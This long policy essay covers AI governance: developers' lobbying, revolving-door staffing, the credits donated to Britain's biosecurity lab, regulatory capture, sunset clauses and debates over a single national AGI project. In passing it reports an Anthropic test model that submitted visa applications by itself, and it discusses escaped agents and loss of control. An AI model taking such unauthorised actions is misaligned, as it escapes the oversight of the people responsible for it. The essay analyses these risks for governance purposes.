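Lobbying by AI developers has grown quickly from a low base. Anthropic first registered to lobby the American government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million, while the AI chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. These filings total $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government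 Oversight, a watchdog, puts the total at $7.5 million, and Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods.

Even the lower figure is more than twice what the American testing centre receives in a quarter, but it is modest for the technology industry. Google alone regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

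Lobbying spending doesn't show that a company got what it wanted, or even which side of an issue it took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. AI companies have tried and failed to persuade Congress to prohibit state AI rules, Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that companies are lobbying for government policies that support them just as much as for light rules.

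People also move in both directions between governments and AI companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the British institute as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google. Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that in that role he publicly praised the government's new biosecurity lab, which Anthropic supports. He knows how the British government makes decisions about AI and whom to contact, though there is no evidence that he did anything improper.

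The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much these moves matter. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one once governments started enforcing rules, because a person who wrote the rules would be valuable to a company. One interviewee mentioned a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who joined Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The case shows why people worry, but the invitation may have had nothing to do with the aide.

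When staff move between companies and a public unit, the risk depends on the direction of the move. A specialist who arrives from a company may trust former colleagues too much, but also knows where the company's tests are weak. An official who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it while still in government. Short secondments involve both kinds of move. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel notes that they build expertise but raise the same revolving-door concerns. It makes more sense to restrict what officials do just before and after they leave than to exclude people with industry experience.

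### The £200 million in AI credits

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will start with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* describes the companies' part as model credits. These work like a prepaid balance, from which the company deducts the price of each use of its models. TechRadar reports that the lab will have to spend the credits on the companies' own models.

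According to the government's text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, plus "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "look to" provide access to its models.

If, for illustration, an AI research agent cost £20 an hour, £200 million in credits would pay for 10 million hours, or more than 1,100 agents working day and night for a year. They could search the scientific literature, compare the genes of new germs and propose vaccine designs. Trusted access may be worth even more than the credits. Developers limit what ordinary users can ask about dangerous biology, so without it the lab might not be able to buy the same help at any price.

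The credits won't cover scientists' salaries, laboratory equipment or animal tests of a vaccine. The money for these has to come from the government's £100 million or from other donors. Adding the credits to the government's money and calling the result a £300 million lab therefore overstates what its director can choose to spend.

The gift probably costs the companies less than its face value, because the price of using a model is higher than the cost of running it on spare chips. If customers are waiting for those chips, the company also gives up sales. Even at full value, Anthropic's £100 million is about 1 percent of the $12 billion in operating expenses that CNA reports for last year. In return, Anthropic gets scientists who know how to use its models, and a good relationship with the British government.

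The lab will not test its donors' models for the government or enforce rules against them, so these donations are much less worrying than a company paying its own inspector. But the lab will work with the medicines regulator to "inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines", a field in which its donors could sell their models. Its scientists may also find that a donor's model gives dangerous help with viruses. A director who needs more credits next year would then have a reason to report the problem quietly or understate it.

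The government itself could come to depend on the companies' goodwill. A minister negotiating the next gift may put off a law the donors dislike. This could happen without any threat from a company, and the minister might not notice the influence.

The government's announcement does not say how long the credits last or who controls publication and data. A few terms would remove most of the danger:

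- The companies commit to fixed amounts and dates, so they can't reduce the credits after a critical finding.
- The lab can publish what it learns about a donor's model once the company has had a set time to fix the problem. The company may correct facts but not remove conclusions.
- The companies do not train models on the lab's questions and see only what they need to prevent misuse. The questions could reveal which biological threats worry Britain.
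- Nobody paid by a donor votes on which models the lab uses or what it tells the medicines regulator. The lab's advisory committee will include people from industry, so this needs a written rule.
- The lab sets aside some public money to repeat important work on a model from a company that isn't a donor.

The last term would cost the most, perhaps £10 million if the lab used a tenth of its public budget. The other terms mainly require the companies to give up influence they presumably say they don't want. Publishing the agreement would let outsiders check it.

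Public computing power could replace only part of the donated credits. The lab would have to queue for it, since British start-ups alone asked for more than 67 million hours of chip time in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That time would be worth £134 million at an illustrative £2 an hour. A public supercomputer also can't run OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models unless the companies hand them over. Refusing the credits to protect the lab's independence would probably slow useful research, so accepting them on published terms looks better.

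### Capture by those in power

A public unit can be free of company influence and still change its findings to suit a minister. Elected politicians are entitled to choose what the unit works on, but a reasonable rule is that they may not alter its findings. When British ministers removed bias from the remit of the AI Security Institute, they announced the decision and told Parliament, so voters could judge it. A minister would break the rule by making the institute soften a finding about a hacking model because the government wanted the developer to build a data centre.

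People disagree about the effects of the American centre's closeness to the White House. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should run such institutions. A White House might be tempted to soften unwelcome findings or to use the centre against a company it was quarrelling with. One director has already lost his job because of the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

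It is also reasonable to hope that the centre will gain attention and money. A small unit deep inside the Commerce Department can produce an excellent report that nobody with power reads, and its independence is then of little use. If the unit reported to someone who sees the president every day, the same finding could lead to a warning to hospitals within hours.

By November, the drawbacks were easier to see than the benefits, because the centre was still not publishing and its budget had not grown. But officials had halted publication months before the informal reporting became known, and a budget takes longer to change than a reporting line. If the centre got more money and published a finding that embarrassed the administration, that would be strong evidence for the hopeful view. More money without publication would show that the White House valued the centre's work, but the public would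 be unable to judge that work.

Protection from companies can make political capture easier. If an institute refuses all private money, one finance minister can punish it by cutting its budget. Other groups may also press a public body to act for them, which *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives as a reason to avoid a central AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies stand to lose income to AI, and they could press the regulator to block competition in the name of safety. That is a good argument for a narrow remit, because an institute that only tests AI for weapons and hacking risks has few ways to protect lawyers from competition.

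### Do warnings about AI protect large companies?

Some critics suspect that large AI companies warn about catastrophe because they want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The best evidence for this comes from other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. New drugs must pass expensive trials, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The banking rules that the United States introduced after the financial crisis made banks safer, but their cost also led many smaller banks to leave the business.

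A $5 million compliance programme costs 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion, but 25 percent for one that brings in $20 million. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that lawmakers who know little about AI turn for advice to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. The former congressional staffer in the study by Wei and colleagues suggested that a large company might want the law to require what it already does. The company would then have few new costs, while its competitors would have to catch up.

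Lawmakers can respond by exempting small companies. The EU's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models start at a very high level of training compute, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Few start-ups come near either threshold. Another interviewee thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because the price of chips already keeps most competitors out.

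Lobbying can produce exemptions. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company, according to Wei and colleagues. Mistral was much smaller than its American rivals, so small companies can also seek rules that favour them.

What large companies lobby for mostly counts against the charge that they want burdensome regulation. They have fought to weaken the EU's rules and to stop American states from making their own. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund set up by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, which has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Wei and colleagues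 also note that some companies accuse others of seeking regulatory capture when it serves their own interests.

Some warnings may still be insincere. A company can publicly support a mild federal law because it would replace stricter state laws. But a danger can be real even if a company profits from warning about it.

The charge is most useful when applied to a particular rule. For example, OpenAI has lobbied for antitrust protection so that competitors can share information. This could help them warn each other about a stolen model, but a broad exemption could also help the largest companies agree on prices or release dates. Congress could limit the exemption to security incidents and let the competition authorities read what the companies share.

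### The American offshore drilling regulator

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated the rig, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them. Government investigators had already found that staff in its revenue office accepted gifts from the industry. They also found that an inspector had checked a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

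The government broke the agency into three bodies, one to lease the seabed, one to enforce safety rules and one to collect the money, so the head of safety no longer had to worry about revenue. But the split couldn't give inspectors the knowledge or the pay of the engineers whose work they inspected. Christopher Carrigan, who studied the agency, questions whether capture explains the disaster. He argues that the agency favoured production because Congress and successive presidents wanted it to. If he is right, splitting the agency would not have protected it from political pressure.

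Britain combines similar roles. Its government tests Anthropic's models and has also signed a deal with the company to help grow the economy, as BusinessCloud reports. The conflict is milder than in offshore drilling, because the AI Security Institute doesn't negotiate investments or collect revenue. Still, the technology minister is responsible for both the institute and the growth of the AI industry. Moving the institute to a separate public body would reduce that conflict, but it would also slow contact with ministers and add another set of managers. The government could start with the easier step of banning anyone negotiating a deal with a developer from seeing or commenting on draft test reports about that developer.

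### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal right of access | A developer withdrawing access after a critical report | A slow law, and less informal help from companies |
| Own compute | Reliance on donated or rented chips | Expensive, and closed models still need the developer's consent |
| Cooling-off period | Officials pleasing a future employer | Fewer applicants, or paid leave |
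| Duty to publish | Ministers or companies hiding a result | Findings may help attackers, and companies may share less |
| Several funders | One funder threatening to leave | More time spent raising and accounting for money |
| Outside review | Mistakes that staff and companies share | Few qualified reviewers have no ties to the industry |

A government should begin by publishing developers' refusals to cooperate. The British institute could report every quarter which developers withheld a model, delayed access or limited its tests. That would take one employee a few days and wouldn't need a law. Refusing would then hurt developers that value their reputation for cooperating. If refusals became common anyway, Parliament would have the evidence it needed to make access compulsory.

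A general duty to publish is harder to design, because ministers can always cite security. The law could require the institute to release a summary within 90 days of each test and let a minister delay only specific dangerous details. An independent reviewer with a security clearance would check each delay.

Cooling-off periods can be fairly inexpensive. If 20 technical staff left an institute each year and it paid each of them $75,000, half a year's salary, to stay away from the companies they had tested, the total would be $1.5 million, or about 2 percent of the British institute's planned yearly budget. The bigger problem is that some good candidates won't apply. A one- or two-year ban on lobbying former colleagues would deter fewer of them than a ban on working in the industry at all. A more basic problem, Wei and colleagues report, is that government ethics offices often don't know the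 AI industry well enough to recognise a conflict of interest.

Several funders are safer than one only if the institute could manage without any one of them. The British institute's Alignment Project, which gives grants for alignment research, has a £27 million budget. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and public bodies from three countries, according to Granted AI (2026), a grants website. The money goes to outside researchers, so the institute's own tests don't depend on it. A compulsory levy on developers would be a better way to fund those tests than gifts. British financial regulators already charge the companies they supervise, and those companies can't withhold the fee when they dislike a decision. The drawback is that developers will demand a say in how the institute spends the levy.

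Outside review is the main protection against shared ways of thinking, but it is easy to do badly. If all the reviewers have worked at frontier developers, they will probably miss what the institute missed. Specialists in disease outbreaks, bank supervision or aviation accidents would need time to learn about AI, but they would be more likely to ask why the institute accepted a company's account of its own model.

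## Keeping the response reversible

A legal right of access and secure funding protect a public unit from companies and ministers, but they also make the unit harder to close. It may outlast the danger that justified it, or keep doing the same work after the danger has changed. Reasonable decisions can gradually create this lock-in without anyone intending it.

### How lock-in builds up

The political scientist Paul Pierson gave the standard account of this process in a 2000 article on path dependence. A process is path-dependent when each step in one direction makes it harder to change course later. Pierson took the idea from economists who studied why inferior technologies survive, and argued that the problem is worse in politics. Unlike a company with a bad product, an agency that performs badly doesn't lose customers to competitors. Politicians also often make the institutions they create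 hard to abolish, because they expect their opponents to govern one day.

Set-up costs can make a response harder to reverse. Suppose a government spends $50 million setting up a unit that costs $20 million a year to run, and later finds a design that would cost $15 million a year to run but another $50 million to set up. Switching would save $5 million a year, so it would take ten years to recover the set-up cost. The government would have chosen the cheaper design at the start, but now it may sensibly keep the one it has.

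People then come to depend on the programme. Staff build careers in it, and contractors hire workers and lobby for renewal. Tooze's newspaper column on AI and the atomic bomb, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996, or nearly $100 billion a year in 1990s dollars. Much of it went to private contractors, who did their best to keep Washington on alert so that the funding continued. Their lobbying made it harder to ask whether the weapons were necessary, though it doesn't show that they weren't, since the Soviet arsenal was real.

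Other rules and bodies also come to depend on a new unit. One of the six purposes of the US Justice Department's new task force is to be the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). If Trump closed the Force, the Justice Department would have to rewrite its arrangements. But the department's task force has absorbed an AI task force that the attorney general had announced only nine months earlier, so governments can still merge such bodies while they are new.

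Finally, ending the programme becomes a political risk. A minister who closes a unit saves a little money, which few voters notice. If an attack follows, voters may blame the minister, even if the unit could not have prevented it.

Emergency powers can long outlast the crisis that prompted them. President Truman declared a national emergency in December 1950, after China entered the Korean War. The fighting stopped in 1953, but the emergency continued by default, without anyone having to argue for keeping it. The government later relied on it during the Vietnam War. In 1973 a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Together they gave the president about 470 special legal powers. Congress passed a law in 1976 that ended these powers two years later, almost 28 years after Truman's declaration.

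### Units built for an early picture of the threat

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. The comparison does have some basis. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he looked at has at least six manufacturers. Governments could therefore monitor the largest training runs by tracking chips and data centres, much as inspectors track uranium.

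That plan depends on the riskiest models being the ones that take the most compute to train. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. A unit with 80 data-centre inspectors would then be looking in the wrong place, and the inspectors would be especially reluctant to accept that.

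A legislature can reduce this risk by fixing the unit's purpose in law and leaving the method to regulations that officials review every year. For example, the law might require the unit to find out which models could cause severe harm, and officials might do this by counting chips this year and use another method later. A unit without a legal basis can adapt quickly, as when British ministers changed their testing institute's remit with an announcement in 2025, but the reasons for such changes aren't always good.

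### Decisions that move into secret

A government that treats AI mainly as a security matter gains some advantages. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a secret warning system that the United States set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could warn a president about a stolen AI model.

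Secrecy is hard to reverse, because the people who might object don't know what officials have decided. An official who wants to release a document also has to take responsibility for any harm that follows. The American testing centre's supposedly temporary halt on publishing is an example.

The Super Intelligence Force could move in the same direction. According to Financial Express, Jay Clayton's appointment gives Trump's AI strategy a strong focus on national security. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael of the Pentagon will build the system companies will use to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Immigration officials need to know about such incidents, but there is little reason to hide this one from the public once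 Anthropic has fixed the fault. A 90-day publication deadline would suit both these reports and test results.

### Government reliance on a few AI vendors

Vaintrob (2025) warns in *The AI Adoption Gap* that growing reliance on AI could weaken the American government's oversight of its AI suppliers. The danger is greatest when there are few suppliers and the government has too few experts to judge alternatives. The Defense Department, one of the most powerful departments, accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts, so it would have the most to lose if the government restricted a supplier.

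Suppose an agency runs 30 systems on one company's model, and moving them all to another model would cost $60 million, or $2 million each. The government then finds a fault in the model and estimates that restricting it would prevent $40 million of harm. The agency will ask for an exemption, and on these figures it has a good case, because moving would cost more than the harm prevented. If the agency had spent $3 million a year keeping its systems ready to run on a second model, the move might cost only $10 million, and the restriction would be worthwhile.

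Donated compute, such as the credits for Britain's biosecurity lab, can create a similar dependence. The sums are larger in the United States. Several developers have committed $2.4 billion in compute to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI in science, according to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

AI companies depend on the government too. Engadget notes that they still need the president's help to win large government contracts, so the government can bargain for now. Its bargaining position will weaken as it runs more of its work on systems it can't replace.

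Vaintrob argues that an agency that refuses to use AI now may have to adopt it in a rush after a crisis, with less time for testing and perhaps fewer suppliers to choose from. It is safer to adopt AI gradually, employ people who can evaluate competing products, and practise switching suppliers. Having two suppliers offers less protection than it appears to if both rent chips from the same cloud company.

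### The case for a single national project

Some people want the government to bring the most advanced AI development into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2024 report by a congressional commission that called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues from the left, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), that a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to a few oligarchs.

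A single national project would give the government much more control. Today, a company that pauses may lose its lead to a less careful rival. A national project could set one list of test results that require a pause, and no domestic competitor would gain from ignoring the list. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, opposes such a project but lists one advantage, which is that the government would have fewer developers to stop if it later wanted to halt AI development.

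Security is another argument for a single project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined foreign states without government help. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could use the government's best protection.

However, the government is unlikely to outspend the companies. According to MIRI's agenda, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of GDP in their most expensive years. That share would be about $145 billion today, or a fifth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. A national project would probably have to take over private data centres or hire their owners, and either would be hard to undo.

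### The case against it

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the fullest comparison of one project with several. Forethought considers the overall effect very unclear, but its best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would put too much power in few hands. With several companies, rivals have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and customers can go elsewhere. A single project would remove these checks and work more closely with the president. At worst, a small group could use it to seize power permanently.

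The government could write other checks into the project's rules, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But Forethought points out that these rules would be a matter of policy, so the government could drop them later. By contrast, a company in a competitive market can't simply decide to stop having competitors.

A single project would also be a single point of failure. If its leaders chose the wrong method for controlling their models, nobody else would be trying a different one at the same scale. Its models would be harder to steal, but they would attract earlier and more serious attacks, and Forethought isn't sure which effect is larger.

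Foreign rivals would respond too. China might combine its own developers, speed up, or try to sabotage the American project. Forethought adds that a project justified by the need to beat China would be politically harder to slow down when slowing down mattered most.

The MIRI team rated four possible paths for the world, including one in which countries build the means to halt dangerous AI development and then use them.

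| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | A harmful regime becomes permanent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with light rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival countries threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These judgements come from people who believe that current development will probably end in catastrophe, and someone less worried would rate the light rules more favourably. In the top row, the team still sees a medium risk of a permanent harmful regime, even though it favours a halt. Whoever controls the world's chips to enforce a halt could misuse that control.

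### Safeguards for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start a national project, but proposes seven safeguards in case it does. They cover reporting, pauses, an independent board, audits, preparation for foreign crises, technology for verifying treaties, and limits on using AI to speed up the research. The safeguards are meant to keep open the option to stop racing if the evidence shows the project can't continue safely.

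Any worried member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. That person might have to justify the pause within an hour, and increasingly senior people would have to approve any extension. Congress would empower a board of technical experts to make the final decision. A simple majority of the board could make reversible decisions, but irreversible ones, including resuming training after a pause, would need a larger majority. On a five-member board that needed four votes, any two members could keep the project paused.

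These are good rules for a project whose leaders want to obey them, but they are harder to enforce on a project powerful enough to ignore its board. Forethought asks what would stop such a project, and MIRI notes in its agenda that changing course may require those in power to give up that power, but neither offers a convincing answer.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends that a coalition of democracies run the first AGI project under an explicitly temporary arrangement and settle the permanent one later. An end date helps only if someone outside the project can enforce it, so the date should fall before the project has its most powerful models. Belfield's plan for a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies handles this better. The project would begin with a pilot and expand only in light of the results, with the remaining private projects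 joining near the end. The partners could still leave after the pilot because the companies would still exist.

A government can merge several AI companies later, but it would struggle to recreate competition once they had pooled their staff, chips and secrets. This is a strong reason to start with strict rules for separate companies, though not a decisive one, because a theft or a loss of control during the race between them would be at least as hard to reverse. A government could prepare for that risk by deciding in advance what evidence would justify a merger.

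### Responses that are too easy to undo

People who expect a catastrophe could fairly object that governments have been much more likely to abandon AI safety measures than to get stuck with them. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training very large models to tell the government about their plans and share safety test results. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it the only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier AI. Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause just as easily.

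The White House accord could disappear in the same way. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies that signed it agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want the independent committee that will judge compliance to meet by 31 January 2027. The dates are useful because everyone can see if a company misses one. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can leave it, and a future president can ignore it.

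Lobbyists and finance ministries can also end a measure quietly. They can halve an institute's budget in under seven years by cutting it 10 percent a year, without having to win a debate about closing the institute. Even the threat of closure does damage, because specialists won't leave good jobs for a unit that may not exist in two years.

A law gives more protection, but it will not last if it is unworkable. Vaintrob warns that agencies drop safeguards they lack the capacity to follow, especially in a crisis. A simple duty that takes a company an hour a month is more likely to survive than a 300-page procedure with the same aim.

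### Asking which mistake could be corrected later

A government deciding whether to make a measure durable or reversible can compare the consequences of being wrong. If keeping an unnecessary measure would waste some money, but lacking a necessary one could lead to deaths, the measure should be hard to remove. If the measure could do permanent damage, it should expire unless people keep voting to renew it.

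| Measure | If it proves unnecessary | If it is missing when needed | Sensible choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to report escaped agents | Companies write some useless reports | Other victims get no warning | Permanent law |
| Training of specialists | Trained people find other work | Replacing them takes years | Funding fixed for several years |
| Power to shut down a model | Officials may abuse it or stop useful services | An attack continues | Permanent law, but usable only in a declared emergency |
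| Secrecy about test results | Mistakes stay hidden | Attackers learn a method that nobody can withdraw | Secrecy for dangerous details only, with a release date |
| Single national project | The government may be unable to break it up | Racing or theft continues | Separate companies, with a plan for a merger |

The national project is the hardest case because a mistake in either direction could be permanent. The best approach is therefore to choose the step that leaves the most options open the following year. People who disagree about the danger will still disagree about which step that is, but they will have a specific question to argue about.

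A single unit can need some powers protected and others set to expire. A legislature could protect a testing institute's access to models and its right to publish, while setting an end date for its power to issue emergency orders. This would make it hard for ministers to silence the institute or for emergency powers to outlast the need for them.

### Tools for ending a measure on time

An end date, often called a sunset clause, works only if the measure stops when nobody acts. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 does this badly because it leaves the required yearly renewal of each emergency to the president, who is usually the person who wants to keep it. Congress is supposed to consider ending each emergency every six months but has mostly ignored that duty. Since 1985, it has also needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to end an emergency over a president's veto. President Carter declared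 an emergency over the Iran hostage crisis in 1979. The hostages came home in 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year since, citing later disputes with Iran.

A better rule is to end a measure on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators wider powers to demand business records, which were due to expire in 2005. It extended them several times, and they lapsed in March 2020 when the House and Senate couldn't agree on another extension. The powers lasted more than 18 years, so an end date doesn't guarantee a quick end, but they ended without a vote to abolish them. Britain's emergency Covid-19 law of 2020 had a two-year limit and a vote in the House of Commons every six months. Most of its temporary powers had ended by the spring of 2022.

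Fixed reviews give legislators something to base their vote on. The review has to come well before the end date, and the people who write it should not depend on the unit for work. A trigger for winding down a unit works like a trigger for spending, except that the stated result starts a reduction. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due on about 12 February 2027 if the 120 days began when it adopted its charter on 15 October, as Stan reports. The Force itself appears to have no public end date, but Congress or the president could set one when the report arrives.

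The following clause is for an invented AI Incident Unit, with 60 staff and $40 million a year, which opens on 1 March 2027.

1. The unit closes on 28 February 2031 unless the legislature votes to continue it. Each renewal lasts at most four years.
2. The national audit office publishes a review by 1 March 2030. No reviewer may have worked for the unit or one of its suppliers in the previous three years. The review states which work the unit should keep, change, stop or hand to another body.
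3. The unit may order a company to disconnect an AI agent only during a declared emergency. The declaration ends after 30 days unless the legislature extends it, and no emergency lasts more than 180 days without a new declaration. The unit publishes its orders within 90 days of the end.
4. If the unit handles fewer than five serious incidents a year for two years in a row, the audit office brings its review forward and considers a merger with the cyber security agency.
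5. No supplier provides more than 60 percent of the unit's AI services. Once a year, the unit works for a week without its largest supplier.
6. Before the end date, the government may not close the unit or cut its budget by more than 10 percent in total without a vote of the legislature.
7. If the unit closes, companies' duty to report incidents continues, and the cyber security agency receives the reports and the unit's records.

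The review comes a year before the vote, so the government has time to fix a fault or find new jobs for the staff. A review costing $1 million would be less than 1 percent of the unit's spending over four years. The trigger in clause 4 starts a review rather than closing the unit, because a quiet period may mean that the danger has passed or that the unit is preventing incidents. The unit counts the incidents itself and might call minor ones serious to stay open, so the audit office should check a sample.

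The legislature could still repeal the whole clause, and should be able to if the threat changes completely, but it would have to do so openly. A minister could not close the unit just by announcing it, and the unit would not stay open just because everyone had forgotten about it.

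## Judging whether a response was proportionate and whether it worked

An audit office that reviews an AI unit before its end date has to judge whether setting it up was reasonable, given what people knew at the time, and whether the unit worked. The answers can differ because a bad decision can turn out well, as when a drunk driver gets home safely, and a government that prepares sensibly for a disaster may never need its preparations.

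### The legal test

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to decide whether a government has restricted people's rights too much. German courts developed the test, at first to limit the police, and Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court gave a well-known version in 2013. The four steps in his version can be applied to a rule requiring companies to get a licence before training very large AI models.

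1. The aim must be legitimate. Preventing attacks on hospitals qualifies, but protecting a favoured company from competition does not.
2. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim. The licence fails this step if the dangerous models turn out to be small ones.
3. The measure must be necessary. The licence fails if something less burdensome, such as a duty to report large training runs, would protect people about as well.
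4. The benefits must outweigh the burden on the people and companies affected. Lawyers call this step the balance.

Lord Reed's case concerned the British Treasury's 2009 decision to ban financial companies from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The judges accepted the aim, but most found the ban unlawful because the Treasury couldn't justify singling out this bank when others posed the same problem. A government that restricted one developer's model and left equally capable ones on sale would invite the same objection.

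A grant to a testing institute restricts nobody's rights, so a court would not normally apply the proportionality test to it. The test's four steps are still a useful checklist for spending, but they only test whether a government does too much. German constitutional law has a separate rule against doing too little, the *Untermaßverbot*, which the Federal Constitutional Court applied in a 1993 abortion judgment. A fair review of an AI response needs both rules, since many critics think the response is too small.

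Necessity is the hardest part of proportionality to judge when nobody knows how well the alternatives work. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, suggest matching the response to how fast a harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. Frequent, fast-spreading harms call for rapid containment, while those that build up slowly leave time for monitoring and adjustment. If the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test models before release, set thresholds in advance and keep a way to shut the system down. On this view, a shutdown power is reasonable for an agent that can break into power stations, but excessive for a chatbot that gives poor careers advice.

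### Precautions and their own risks

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Under its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This allows a government to fund tests for dangerous AI capabilities before anyone has used those capabilities to cause a catastrophe, but it gives no guidance on how much to spend.

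The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proving that a risky activity is safe on the people who want to carry it out. A group of scientists and campaigners set out this version in the Wingspread Statement in 1998. Under it, an AI company would have to prove that a model was harmless before releasing it, or perhaps before training it.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because precautions carry risks too. Banning a model that finds software flaws might prevent some attacks, but it might also leave hospitals with flaws that the model would have found. A government that must forbid anything plausibly dangerous can therefore neither allow the model nor ban it. Precautions that individuals take can also cause deaths. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans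 drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads in the following year as a result.

The best reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Steel, who argues that a precaution must meet the same standard that justifies it. If a government restricts AI because there is a plausible path to catastrophe, it must check whether the restriction creates another such path, and choose a different restriction if it does. A duty to report escaped agents and a pause of a few weeks both meet this standard easily. A single national AI project is much harder to justify, because if a plausible risk of losing control of AI is a reason to build it, a plausible risk of permanent tyranny is also a reason not to.

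Steel's rule answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis, but someone still has to decide which dangers are plausible. If the standard is very low, any frightening story is enough to block any action. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, so his view is closer to Steel's than it first appears.

### The year-2000 computer repairs

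Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs between 1995 and 2001, or roughly $365 each. When 2000 arrived, very little went wrong.

Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, concluded that much of the money had been wasted. Countries such as Italy that had done far less also had few problems, as did many small businesses that had done nothing.

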